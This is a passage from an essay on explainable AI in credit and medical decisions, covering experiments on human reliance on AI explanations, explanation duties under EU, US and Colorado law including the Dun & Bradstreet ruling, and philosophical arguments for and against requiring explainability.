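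Affected people sometimes have good reasons not to want an explanation. In interviews for *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), people said they might already know the reason, might not understand the explanation, or might get it at a bad moment. Others wanted explanations mainly so they could appeal, and one American participant said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal."

The outcome also affects which explanations people like. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) compared targeted advertising with loan applications and found that counterfactual explanations were unpopular unless the outcome was negative. That makes sense, since a customer whose loan was approved has little use for a list of changes that would have led to a refusal. The finding also strengthens the case for explaining refusals without waiting for a request.

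### Persuasive text and experienced evaluators

A language model's explanation can be persuasive enough to do harm. The bank would take on this risk if it showed clerks an explanation every time because a button might let them avoid awkward facts. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes an experiment by researchers at Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington, in which 228 experienced evaluators reviewed innovation proposals.

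Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that evaluators agreed more often with a panel of four experts when they received only an AI recommendation to pass or reject each proposal. This improvement disappeared when a language model's explanation came with the recommendation. Explanations had the most effect when the AI recommended rejection, making evaluators more willing to reject the proposal. Evaluators who read them advanced fewer proposals that the experts would have rejected, but also rejected substantially more that the experts would have advanced.

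The expert panel could have been wrong too, and nobody yet knows which proposals would have succeeded. The result should still worry a bank whose model writes a fluent paragraph in favor of each refusal, because the clerk might refuse more people who would have repaid and have a ready-made reason for doing so. Experience didn't protect these evaluators, which suggests that professionals may not do much better than the volunteers in online experiments.

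Chan's findings support showing explanations by default, and this experiment supports keeping them hidden, but they concern different kinds of explanation. Chan's explanations revealed an uncomfortable fact about the AI, while a paragraph defending a rejection argues for following the AI's recommendation. The bank could show the clerk the facts for every application, including the main factors and any sign that a protected characteristic mattered. It could put the written argument behind a button, or make it available only after she has entered her own decision. I know of no experiment that has tested this combination.

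### What short online tasks leave out

Many of these findings come from online tasks that took half an hour or less. In that time, people don't see enough explanations to be overloaded, which is the problem that offering them on request is meant to prevent. Buçinca's participants answered 26 questions, and Warren's assessed eight claims. A clerk who handles 100 applications a day might read the explanations carefully in her first week and ignore them by her third month. The button for requesting explanations could also lose its effect if people stop pressing it or press it without thinking.

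Short tasks also give people little chance to develop knowledge-based trust. Kokje's participants got no feedback, so they couldn't learn which kinds of faces the model got wrong. A clerk who hears about defaults and complaints may learn when a model's advice needs checking. Kokje and colleagues note that people who match faces for a living are no better at it than others, but that regular practice with an AI's advice might still help.

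Researchers also have to choose between a realistic error rate and one high enough to give them mistakes to study. Kokje and colleagues kept their model's real accuracy and had very few mistakes to analyze. Buçinca and colleagues made their AI wrong a quarter of the time, which gave them more cases but may have made people more suspicious than they would be of a more accurate system. How useful trust or suspicion is depends on how often the AI is wrong, so neither result applies directly to a model with a different error rate.

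The explanations in these studies were often unusual. Buçinca's came from a simulated AI that erred only by failing to recognize an ingredient, and Warren and colleagues edited theirs for consistency and quality. Real explanations may misrepresent how the model reached its decision in ways that are harder to spot. If the bank's software names the wrong factor, a careful clerk will waste her time checking it.

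Pressing a key is also much easier than writing to a bank and waiting a month for an answer, and refused applicants have far more at stake than a participant hoping for a small bonus. The request rates of 26.5% and 12.6% are therefore almost no use for estimating how many refused applicants would ask for an explanation. These experiments also didn't test whether an explanation helps someone overturn a wrong decision, which is often why applicants want one.

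A bank could learn more by randomly assigning clerks to see explanations by default or on request, and following them for a year. Measuring the results would be harder than in a face-matching task, because the bank finds out whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. To detect wrong refusals, it would have to approve a random sample of the applicants it meant to refuse, or have a second team review their files again without the model's advice.

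## When the law requires an explanation

A bank can experiment with when its clerks see explanations, but it has less freedom over what it tells applicants. Under the main laws, a company's duty to explain begins with one of four events: the company is about to use an automated system, a decision goes against someone, someone asks for an explanation, or a court or regulator orders one. None of these laws requires a company to explain every automated decision.

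In the European Union, the relevant laws are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied to personal data since 2018, and the AI Act. In the United States, the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers refusals of credit. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* and California's regulations under its consumer privacy law are broader, and both take effect on January 1, 2027. Australia's Privacy Act will include a disclosure duty from December 10, 2026.

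| Event | Law | Who must tell people what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | Organizations that fully automate important decisions: that they do so, the general logic and the likely consequences | When they collect the data, or within about a month if they get the data elsewhere |
| Before use | Colorado | Organizations using a system: that they use it, and how to learn more | Before they use it |
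| Before use | California | Larger businesses: how the system works and how to opt out | At or before collection of the data |
| Before use | Australia | Organizations under the Privacy Act: the kinds of decisions and data involved | In their privacy policies |
| Adverse decision | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lenders: their main reasons, or the right to ask for them | 30 days after a complete application |
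| Adverse decision | Colorado | Organizations using a system: the decision, the system's part in it and the person's rights | 30 days after the decision |
| Request | GDPR, Article 15 | Organizations that fully automate important decisions: how they used the person's data to reach the result | One month, or three for complex requests |
| Request | AI Act, Article 86 | Organizations using a high-risk system: its role and the main elements of the decision | No stated deadline |
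| Request | California | Larger businesses: how the system processed the person's data and how they used the result | 45 days, which they can extend |
| Order | GDPR, Article 58 | Any organization: whatever information the data protection authority needs | When the authority orders it |

### Notice before use

A notice before a decision can only describe how a system works in general, and Australia's new duty requires little more than that. If an organization's computer programs make, or substantially help to make, decisions that could significantly affect people's rights or interests, its privacy policy must state the kinds of decisions and the kinds of personal information the programs use. A refused applicant could read the policy and learn that software had probably scored her, but the duty doesn't entitle her to the reasons. In Colorado, a prominent public notice, such as a link near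 the application form, is enough.

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that California requires much more. The notice must cover the categories of personal information that affect the system's output, whether that output is the only factor in the decision, and what role people play. It must also describe how the business would decide if the consumer opted out. Businesses must offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision, with exceptions for some hiring and admissions tools.

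An opt-out is useful only to someone who hears about it before the decision. The notice matters for the other rights mainly because people can't ask about a system they have never heard of.

### Reasons after a refusal

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. A lender can list its specific, principal reasons in the refusal letter or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, it isn't enough to say that she didn't meet the lender's internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score. If the lender relied on a credit report, a second federal law requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and to disclose any credit score it used.

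There is no exception for opaque models. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said so in guidance in 2022, but the duty comes from the act and the regulation, so lenders would have it even without the guidance.

Colorado's act covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services, with exemptions for many insurers and health-care providers. It applies to refusals, and also to worse terms if they are likely to limit someone's access to the service. That could help an applicant who gets a loan at too high a rate and wouldn't think to ask why, although a slightly higher rate probably wouldn't count.

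The legislature left out most cases where an explanation would be worth little or do harm. The act doesn't apply to advertising, product recommendations or search, and it exempts systems for preventing fraud and money laundering.

The act doesn't actually require an organization to give its reasons. It requires a plain-language description of the decision and of the part the system played. The reasons come from the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), which the department has since revised. Under that draft, an organization has to describe the principal reasons specifically and accurately, and also disclose:

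- any inference it relied on, and the data behind the inference;
- the person's score, if a score was among the reasons;
- any fact that led to automatic refusal, such as a credit score of 580;
- any missing information, and what the person would have to supply.

In the draft's example, a landlord charges a tenant a deposit of two months' rent because a system predicted property damage. He would have to tell her that her risk score was 82 out of 100 and was based on her rental history and credit score.

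An organization that can't accurately explain the principal reasons for a decision against someone would be breaking the law. Since nobody knows in advance which decisions those will be, the requirement in effect covers the whole system. A bank could still use an opaque model, but only with a post hoc method good enough to identify the real reasons.

Lenders wouldn't have to send two letters. A federal credit notice satisfies the Colorado act if it also includes the state's instructions for getting more information, correcting data and requesting a human review.

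### Whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation

Lawyers argued for years over whether Europeans have a right to an explanation. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorizes it or the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person still has at least the right to have a human step in, to express her point of view and to contest the decision.

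That list doesn't mention an explanation, but Recital 71 says the safeguards should include the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals introduce an EU law and help courts interpret its articles, but they aren't binding themselves.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi concluded in 2017 that the right did not exist, because lawmakers had put it only in the recital. Article 15 does let people request "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. However, Articles 13 and 14 use the same words for notices that organizations give before any decision, when the information can only be general. On this reading, the bank could answer the applicant's request with a general description of its model.

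Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year, in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, that the information has to be meaningful to the person who asks for it, and therefore good enough for her to use her other rights. This seems the better reading, since an applicant can hardly contest a refusal if she doesn't know what it was based on. But the wording supported either reading, and the question stayed open until the Court of Justice of the European Union decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in 2025.

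### The Dun & Bradstreet case

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused to give or extend a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the Court calls CK. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had assessed her automatically, and the operator concluded from the result that she couldn't afford the contract.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that it didn't have to tell her more because of a trade secret. It had already given her a score and said that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that this wasn't enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at the score.

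The decision became final, but Dun & Bradstreet gave CK no further information. When she asked the City of Vienna to enforce the decision, the city refused, saying the company had already met its obligations. She then took the city to court.

The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the company should disclose. He said it should disclose the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. He also wanted a list of the scores the company had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the company's answer.

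The court had good reason to want a check. The information Dun & Bradstreet had given CK showed that her credit was very good, yet the actual assessment had led to the conclusion that she couldn't pay €10 a month.

#### What counts as meaningful information

On February 27, 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. The Court looked to the purpose of the right and concluded that people who don't understand the reasons for a decision can't effectively express their view of it or contest it, so the rights in Article 22 would not fully protect them.

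The company has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must show her which of her data the company used. The Court therefore required what Rosenfeld and Richardson call faithfulness and explicitness.

The Court held that a company can't meet the duty by providing a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed account of every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible. It also held that complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining, so companies that use opaque models must still explain their decisions.

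The Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation that tells CK to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. That amounts to a counterfactual explanation, such as "We would have approved you with an income of 4."

That sentence alone doesn't meet the Court's other requirement, though, because it doesn't show that the bank also used her missed payments. A company would be wise to list the data as well. Otherwise it could choose the least embarrassing of many true counterfactuals, the danger Bordt and colleagues described.

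The ruling gives CK less help in checking whether an explanation is true. She can get a copy of her own data and correct it, and she can demand to know why the actual assessment differed from the one the company described to her. But the Court didn't give her a right to the list of other people's scores. If checking an explanation requires such data, an authority or a court has to do it.

#### Who decides what is a trade secret

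Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when doing so would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket rule. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, has to give the information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see, but it shouldn't withhold everything.

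Colorado lets the company decide first whether information is a trade secret. The company may then withhold it without showing it to anyone, as long as it notifies the consumer. The European procedure is better for the applicant because a company with something to hide can't judge its own claim. But the procedure is slow and expensive, and few people would go through it over a phone contract.

### When a person makes the final decision

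The GDPR rights that CK relied on apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. If the bank's clerk looks at the score of 0.62 and then makes her own decision to refuse the applicant, the bank might argue that it doesn't have to explain the refusal.

The Court of Justice had already narrowed that escape in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), a case about a German credit agency. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company draws strongly on the score to decide whether to make a contract with someone. So a credit agency can't avoid the duty just because its customer issues the refusal. The same reasoning seems to apply, though less certainly, to a bank's own model if its clerk nearly always follows it.

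In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make clear that a company may automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The proposal kept the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision.

Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that people make based on a system's output. It applies to most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including most credit scoring. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can get "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organization using the system. This right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide one. The GDPR would therefore govern a fully automated refusal by the bank, while Article 86 would usually govern a refusal by the clerk.

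Mahale treats this right as in force since August 2, 2026, even though in July the EU postponed the main duties for listed high-risk systems to December 2, 2027. A bank might dispute that date. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the Commission's original proposal would have postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk along with the duties. If the final text does the same, the bank could argue that no system is officially high-risk yet.

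California's rules are much easier to avoid. Zweifel-Keegan explains that they apply only when a system substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't cover a decision if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. A bank whose clerks meet these conditions has no duty to explain under these rules, even if the model's output misleads them.

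Colorado's act applies whenever the output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor in it. This is the better test for loans because a person's involvement is weak evidence that the system didn't determine the result. Buçinca and colleagues found that people often follow wrong advice they are free to reject.

### The dispute over Colorado's rules

Colorado passed an earlier AI law in 2024 but never put it into practice. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, the attorney general said he wouldn't enforce it over the summer of 2026 after a federal lawsuit challenged the law, and a Trump administration executive order against state AI laws has added to the uncertainty.

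The governor signed the replacement on May 14, 2026. It omits the old law's duty of reasonable care, risk-management programs and impact assessments, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*. The new law relies much more on telling people about decisions after they are made, so the quality of those disclosures matters more.

The attorney general has to adopt final rules by January 1, 2027. The department published its first draft on August 11 and a revised one on October 6, and held a hearing on October 26. The act does not require the rules to be finished before it takes effect on January 1, although Davis Polk writes that it does. If the rules were late, organizations would still have to describe the decision and the system's role, but might not have to give their reasons.

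Business groups want more time to comply. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. The attorney general has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw objects that such a statement isn't binding and doesn't define those terms. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups made similar complaints about timing, and about conflicts with existing laws.

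This complaint is reasonable, because a company can rewrite a letter in a few weeks but may need much longer to find out whether its explanation method identifies the real reasons. A published grace period for that part of the rules would be fairer than a promise of leniency.

The Chamber also opposes several of the rules themselves, including the one on when a system counts as having influenced a decision. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* reports that the department asked the public to choose between two tests, because the choice could decide whether the law covers some of the most common recruiting tools. Under the October draft, the department would presume that a system influenced a decision if its output was about the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision was consistent with it. Crenshaw argues that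 this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently.

He is right that agreement doesn't prove influence. But an organization can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. The bank can prove this far more easily than the applicant can disprove it. If its clerk records her decision before she sees the score, as in some of the experiments on reliance, the bank will have the evidence it needs.

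The draft requires organizations to name each source of personal data, including data brokers, courts and former employers. The Chamber disputes this too, and wants them to disclose only categories, such as "public records". A category is nearly useless to an applicant whose record has been mixed up with that of someone with the same name, because she has to know which database to correct. The Chamber has a better argument about earlier sources. The draft presumes that a bank knows where its data broker got a record, but the bank may not.

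The Chamber also objects to disclosing final scores, which it says could help people commit fraud or work out how a model operates. This is true of a very simple model. The bank's scorecard has only three numbers (2, 0.5 and −1.5), so three applicants could usually calculate them by comparing their scores, incomes and missed payments. Working out an opaque model would take far more cases. The objection is therefore strongest for understandable models, which regulators have reason to encourage. But the bank could publish its scorecard without much harm if it verifies the inputs, because an applicant can't invent a higher income when the bank checks her pay.

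Consumer groups think the draft is too weak. In joint comments submitted in October, the privacy organization EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay called the proposed rules a positive step but said some provisions would let organizations evade their responsibilities. EPIC's Kara Williams made the same point at the hearing.

The act gives them grounds for concern. Only the attorney general can enforce its disclosure duties, so an applicant who gets a letter that explains nothing can't sue under the act. Unless a violation is knowing or repeated, the attorney general generally has to give the organization 60 days to fix it if he thinks it can be fixed. The right to a human review applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which a large bank might interpret narrowly for small loans.

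### Whether a legal explanation can be useless

Critics of these laws argue that a company can satisfy them with an explanation that is useless to the person who receives it. This can easily happen with American credit notices.

According to the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against an applicant. The lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the applicant's residence was too short. The commentary also accepts more than one way to choose which reasons to give. The lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants or for those who only just passed.

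This choice can decide whether she discovers a mistake. Take the applicant with an income of 3 and two missed payments, whose score of 0.5 was below the cutoff of 1. Suppose that those who only just pass have an average income of 4 and two missed payments (an invented figure):

| Factor | Her points | Average, all applicants | Average, those who just pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
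| Missed payments | −3.0 | −0.75 | −3.0 |

Compared with all applicants, she falls furthest behind on missed payments, but income is the only factor on which she falls behind those who only just passed. A letter based on the second comparison therefore needn't mention missed payments. If the bank's data are wrong and she missed only one payment, her score should have been 2 and the bank should have approved her. That letter would be lawful, but she couldn't tell from it that the data were wrong.

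Colorado's August draft has some of the same weakness. It would accept "credit score and length of employment" as a specific reason, and even "health condition information", which doesn't identify the condition that counted against someone or where the information came from.

Regulators can correct much of this by changing what the notices must contain. For example, the bank could easily add the dates of the missed payments so that the applicant could check them. Colorado's draft would correct some of the problem by requiring the actual score, the fact behind an automatic refusal and any missing information, and by letting people request the names of the sources. A tenant who learns that she didn't supply enough rental history knows what to send, but under the draft the landlord needn't consider it unless she requests a human review.

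Regulators could also decide which comparison lenders must use. Comparing the applicant with people who barely passed is more useful if she wants to be approved next time, while comparing her with everyone is more likely to reveal an unusual entry in her file. Since the letter costs little, regulators have a good case for requiring both.

A duty to explain can also protect people who never read the explanation. If a bank must state its reasons accurately, it has to find out what they are before it can safely use a model, and it may discover a fault while doing so. Colorado also requires organizations to keep records of their compliance for three years. The attorney general could use those records to compare the reasons in a thousand letters with the model's behavior. That would take staff, and the act provides for the equivalent of 0.4 of a full-time employee in its first budget year.

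CK's case supports the critics on enforcement. Dun & Bradstreet told her she had a good credit rating, which contradicted its actual assessment. More than five years passed between the Austrian decision in her favor and the Court of Justice's ruling, and the case then went back to Vienna. By then, an explanation was of little use to her for a €10 phone contract. But the ruling applies throughout the EU, so other people in her position can cite it when they first write to the company.

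## Whether AI systems should have to be explainable at all

The Court of Justice ruled that CK had a right to an explanation because she couldn't contest the refusal without one. Some philosophers would first ask how often the company's assessments were right. They think people may use a sufficiently reliable system even if nobody can explain its decisions. Others reply that a bank owes an applicant reasons however reliable its system is, or that a system's reliability is a poor guide to how well people decide when they use it.

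### London on medicine

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London published an influential argument against requiring explanations from medical AI. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Doctors should use whatever leads to the fewest harmful mistakes.
2. They can test how well a method works without knowing why it works.
3. Medical theories about why something works are often missing or wrong.
4. Requiring explanations would sometimes mean using a less accurate system.
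5. So where doctors know little about the underlying causes, they shouldn't put explainability ahead of accuracy.

*Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) quotes some of London's evidence about medical theories. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century without being sure why it works. Theories have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed they were wrong.

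Understandable models often match opaque ones on data in tables, so requiring explanations often doesn't make a system less accurate. It may do so with scans, and where it does, London's argument for putting accuracy first is strong, because explaining why the system missed a tumor doesn't help the patient.

Buijsman's main objection is that aspirin is a treatment, not a decision. A doctor who had no idea how aspirin worked could still say that she prescribed it because her patient had a headache and aspirin had helped other people with headaches. An opaque diagnostic system doesn't provide even this kind of reason, because nobody knows which symptoms led to the diagnosis. The objection seems right. London shows that a good explanation of a medical decision needn't include the mechanism of the disease, but not that doctors can do without an explanation of the decision.

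Testing can also miss a fault that an explanation would reveal. *Machine learning in medicine* (Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman, 2021) recalls a model that separated huskies from wolves perfectly, but only by detecting snow in the background. London could answer that developers should test such a model on pictures without snow. But they would have to think of snow first, and an explanation that highlighted the background would make them think of it. That is a good reason to give developers explanations during testing, though it doesn't follow that every doctor or patient needs one afterwards.

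London has a better answer to a medical example that people often cite against him. A network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than others, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. He points out that the prediction was correct for patients who receive the usual care. The danger lay in using it to decide who needs intensive care, which nobody had tested it for. He proposes approving systems only for the specific tasks on which they have been tested.

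### Computational reliabilism

London's view fits process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't say why the process works. *Grounds for trust* (2019) gives the example of Peter, who is justified in believing that 2 + 2 = 4 because counting small numbers usually gives the right answer. The paper then replaces counting with a computer simulation. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the idea to algorithms in general, and to machine learning in particular, under the name "computational reliabilism".

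Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argued in 2021 that a doctor is justified in trusting the chemotherapy dose that an opaque system recommends if the system is reliable. By "reliable" they mean more than accurate on a test. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman 2026) illustrates the difference with a system that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. The system might score well on test data, but it wouldn't count as reliable because experts know that the shape of a face isn't a sign of criminality.

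Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation tools can't make an opaque system transparent. Suppose a program produces a heatmap meant to show how an opaque system works. The user has no reason to believe the heatmap unless she knows that the program describes the system correctly. To know that, she would need an explanation of the program, then an explanation of that explanation, and so on without end.

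Buijsman replies that the regress stops early because some methods describe part of *A*'s behavior in a way that is correct by construction. For example, anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by entering the changed figures. The user then trusts the explanation because it passed a test, which is a reliabilist reason. Durán and Jongsma could see this as some support for their view, but it isn't an objection to explanations.

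A more serious difficulty is that a system can be reliable overall but unreliable for a particular patient. In an invented example, a system is right for 98% of 900 typical patients and 50% of 100 unusual ones, which makes it right in 932 of 1,000 cases. A doctor who knows only the overall figure will trust the system far too much when an unusual patient comes in.

Reliabilism also concerns what people may believe, not what they may do. A bank could be justified in believing that an applicant will probably default and still act wrongly by refusing her because of her ethnicity. Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why reliabilism is not enough*, argue along these lines that in some high-stakes fields reliability doesn't give a decision the moral justification it also needs.

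### Krishnan's replies

Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) questions whether there is an important black box problem at all, and goes through three purposes that explanations might serve. According to Pedeferri's summary in *Against Interpretability* (2021), Krishnan holds that people want explanations only as a means to other things, such as fairness, and that there may be other ways to get those. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, starts from a similar idea, but thinks opacity in medicine becomes a problem when it prevents a model from working in new settings or harms how clinicians and machines decide together.

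If people want an explanation so that they can be justified in believing an output, she replies that the system's reliability may already justify that belief. She adds that a causal account of a network often isn't a justification, just as a list of which neurons fired wouldn't justify a person's answer. This is true of a list of the network's calculations, but "the model counted two missed payments" is also a causal account, and a loan applicant can dispute it.

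Krishnan thinks people can address discrimination without explaining the model, by comparing outcomes between groups, examining the training data and correcting the model. Her case is strong. Yoon and colleagues cite a health insurance algorithm that was biased against Black Americans as an example of how opacity hides injustice, but researchers exposed that bias by analysing large amounts of data, without seeing inside the algorithm. An explanation would probably have saved them work. However, group data can't show whether the bias changed the result for a particular patient.

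When a doctor and an AI system reach different conclusions, someone has to decide between them. Krishnan thinks that to do this, it is enough to know which features the system tracks. If the system relies on different signs than the doctor does, agreement between them is strong evidence that both are right.

A calculation shows what this can and can't do. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time and a system 90%, on a yes-or-no question, and that their mistakes are independent. When they agree, the chance that they are right is

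$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1} \approx 0.97$$

When they disagree, the chance that the system is right is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} \approx 0.69$$

If accuracy is all the doctor has to go on, she should therefore defer to the system, and she will then be wrong in almost a third of their disagreements. To do better, she needs a way to tell when she is right. Buijsman notes that when two people disagree about the same evidence, they ask each other for reasons, and that a list of the features each considered is a poor substitute.

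Krishnan doesn't claim to have shown that people should abandon the idea of interpretability. She grants that scientists may need it to make discoveries, and that the public may refuse to accept opaque systems.

### Robbins on decisions and systems

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, thinks most calls for explainable AI are misdirected. He expects his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, but not when she suddenly starts to dance. Some of the things children do require an explanation because of the harm they cause, but it would be absurd to conclude that children themselves must be explainable. Likewise, some of the things AI systems do require an explanation because of the harm they cause. People usually demand reasons from each other under the same conditions.

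Robbins worries that a general requirement for AI to be explainable would forbid useful systems. One of his examples is software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It recognized cardiac arrest with 93% accuracy, against 73% for human operators, and did so 30 seconds sooner on average. He argues that the software can't cause harm, because at worst it misses a case that the operator would have had to recognize alone without it.

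That is too optimistic, as he partly admits in a footnote. Operators might come to assume that nobody is having a cardiac arrest unless the software reports one, and this kind of overreliance is common. But an explanation would hardly help an operator with seconds to act. She needs to know how often the software misses a case.

In practice, though, a duty to explain certain decisions still restricts which systems a bank can use, as Colorado's draft rules would.

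#### The catch

Robbins also argues that explainable machine learning defeats its own purpose. His argument has four steps:

1. If a decision requires an explanation, a person must be able to check that the system's reasons are acceptable.
2. She can check them only if she already knows which considerations are acceptable.
3. If she knows that, a programmer can write those considerations into an ordinary program.
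4. So machine learning is unnecessary wherever explanations of it would be useful.

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan applicant because she is short. Anyone can see that height is irrelevant, and Robbins argues that the bank then already knows to consider things like debt and income, so it can write an ordinary program that considers only those. If a medical system's explanation is instead the exact color of a patient's eyes, doctors can't tell whether that is a good reason without testing it. If it held up, they could add it to an ordinary program too.

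Being able to recognize good reasons does not mean we can program them. Buijsman points out that people can tell whether someone is driving well, or has correctly identified a cat, without being able to write down the rules. Researchers turned to machine learning because such rules are so hard to write.

Robbins's argument fails even for loans, where the considerations are easy to list. A bank may know that income and missed payments are acceptable considerations but not how much weight to give each. It has to learn the weights from past loans, and it can use machine learning to do this and produce a scorecard that people can read. Robbins contrasts opaque machine learning with rules written by people, which leaves out models that a computer learns and a person can check.

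His practical advice is sounder than the argument for it. If a decision requires reasons and the only available model is opaque, there is a strong case against letting the model decide.

### What a bank owes the people it refuses

Robbins thinks the explanation is for the person who uses the system, because its purpose is to keep that person in control. He doubts that a refused applicant could judge whether her debt-to-income ratio justified the refusal. Other philosophers think the applicant is owed an explanation even if she has no control over the decision.

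Kate Vredenburgh (2022) bases a right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy. Buijsman and Robinson (2022), in *AI and the Value of Explanations*, both describe her view, which one can set out as follows:

1. People have a strong interest in being able to look after themselves when institutions hold power over them.
2. To do that, they need to know the rules well enough to plan, and the reasons for a decision well enough to get mistakes and unfairness corrected.
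3. Without explanations they often can't know either.
4. So institutions owe them explanations.

This answers Robbins fairly well. The applicant may not know what ratio of debt to income is too high, but she knows her debts and can see that the bank has the wrong figure. She can also ask someone with more expertise to judge the rest.

Bram Vaassen (2022) makes a related argument from autonomy. People can't shape their lives according to their own goals if they don't know how important decisions about them depend on what they do. B. Chan (2023, not the Chan who ran the loan-officer experiments) applies the idea to medicine, arguing that doctors must be able to explain a diagnosis or recommended treatment to respect a patient's dignity and autonomy.

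Respecting autonomy doesn't always mean choosing the explainable system, though. A patient who understands the choice might prefer an opaque system that gives the right diagnosis more often, and it would be odd to overrule her for the sake of her autonomy. The argument supports a waivable right to an explanation better than it supports a ban on opaque systems. It is also stronger for loans than for medicine, since an applicant usually can't choose which model the bank uses.

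Seth Lazar (2024) considers the whole political community as well as the person who receives the decision. He argues that AI systems create and intensify relations of power, and that power has to meet standards of legitimacy and proper authority if people are to remain free, equal and collectively in charge. A community can't hold power to those standards if nobody can explain how that power is used. On this view, a system that allocated welfare payments perfectly could still be illegitimate.

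Lotteries are a useful test of these arguments. If a school has 100 equally qualified applicants for 50 places and draws lots, it can only explain a child's rejection by describing the draw. Most people would still accept the result, because they know the rule, they can check that the school followed it, and no fact about the child could have changed the outcome. A credit refusal is different because the bank claims that something about the applicant justifies it. This suggests that an institution owes people individual reasons when it judges them as individuals, and that otherwise explaining the procedure may be enough.

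#### Whether a general account would do

Some philosophers have proposed explaining the procedure even for judgments about individuals. Michele Loi and colleagues (2021), and Buijsman in earlier work, suggest publishing a system's goals, how its designers turned those goals into measurable targets, and how well it meets them. A citizen could use this information to object to the whole system, and providing it doesn't require explaining the system's internal workings. But Buijsman concedes that it doesn't help a citizen challenge a single decision by a generally acceptable system.

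Even an individual explanation might be the wrong kind. Savulescu, Babic and Cohen argue that post hoc methods are supposed to give motivating reasons, which actually move someone to act, but give at most normative reasons, which justify the act. If they are right, the applicant would get a justification of the decision when she needs a faithful explanation of it.

Their claim is too sweeping, because people can test some methods, such as counterfactuals. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* also argues that an explanation that only approximates a system can still help users understand how it behaves and help clinicians justify decisions they made with it. That may be enough for a clinician who has other evidence. But the argument is a poor defense of a bank's explanations, because the bank could use the approximation to justify a refusal it made for another reason.

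Robinson sees less of a conflict between opaque systems and what people are owed. He thinks explanations from banks and governments matter mostly because people can use them to challenge and improve decisions. He considers current explanation methods good enough for that, even though they find correlations rather than causes. He makes exceptions for cases such as criminal sentencing, where the specific causal reasons matter, and end-of-life care, where giving an explanation shows respect for someone as an equal.

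Even when a model relies on correlations, a test can show what caused its decision. If a tester changes only the applicant's debts and the model then approves her, her debts caused the original refusal. The test doesn't show whether debts cause people to default, but an applicant contesting a refusal usually needs to know what caused the model's output.

### Whether machines should meet a higher standard than people

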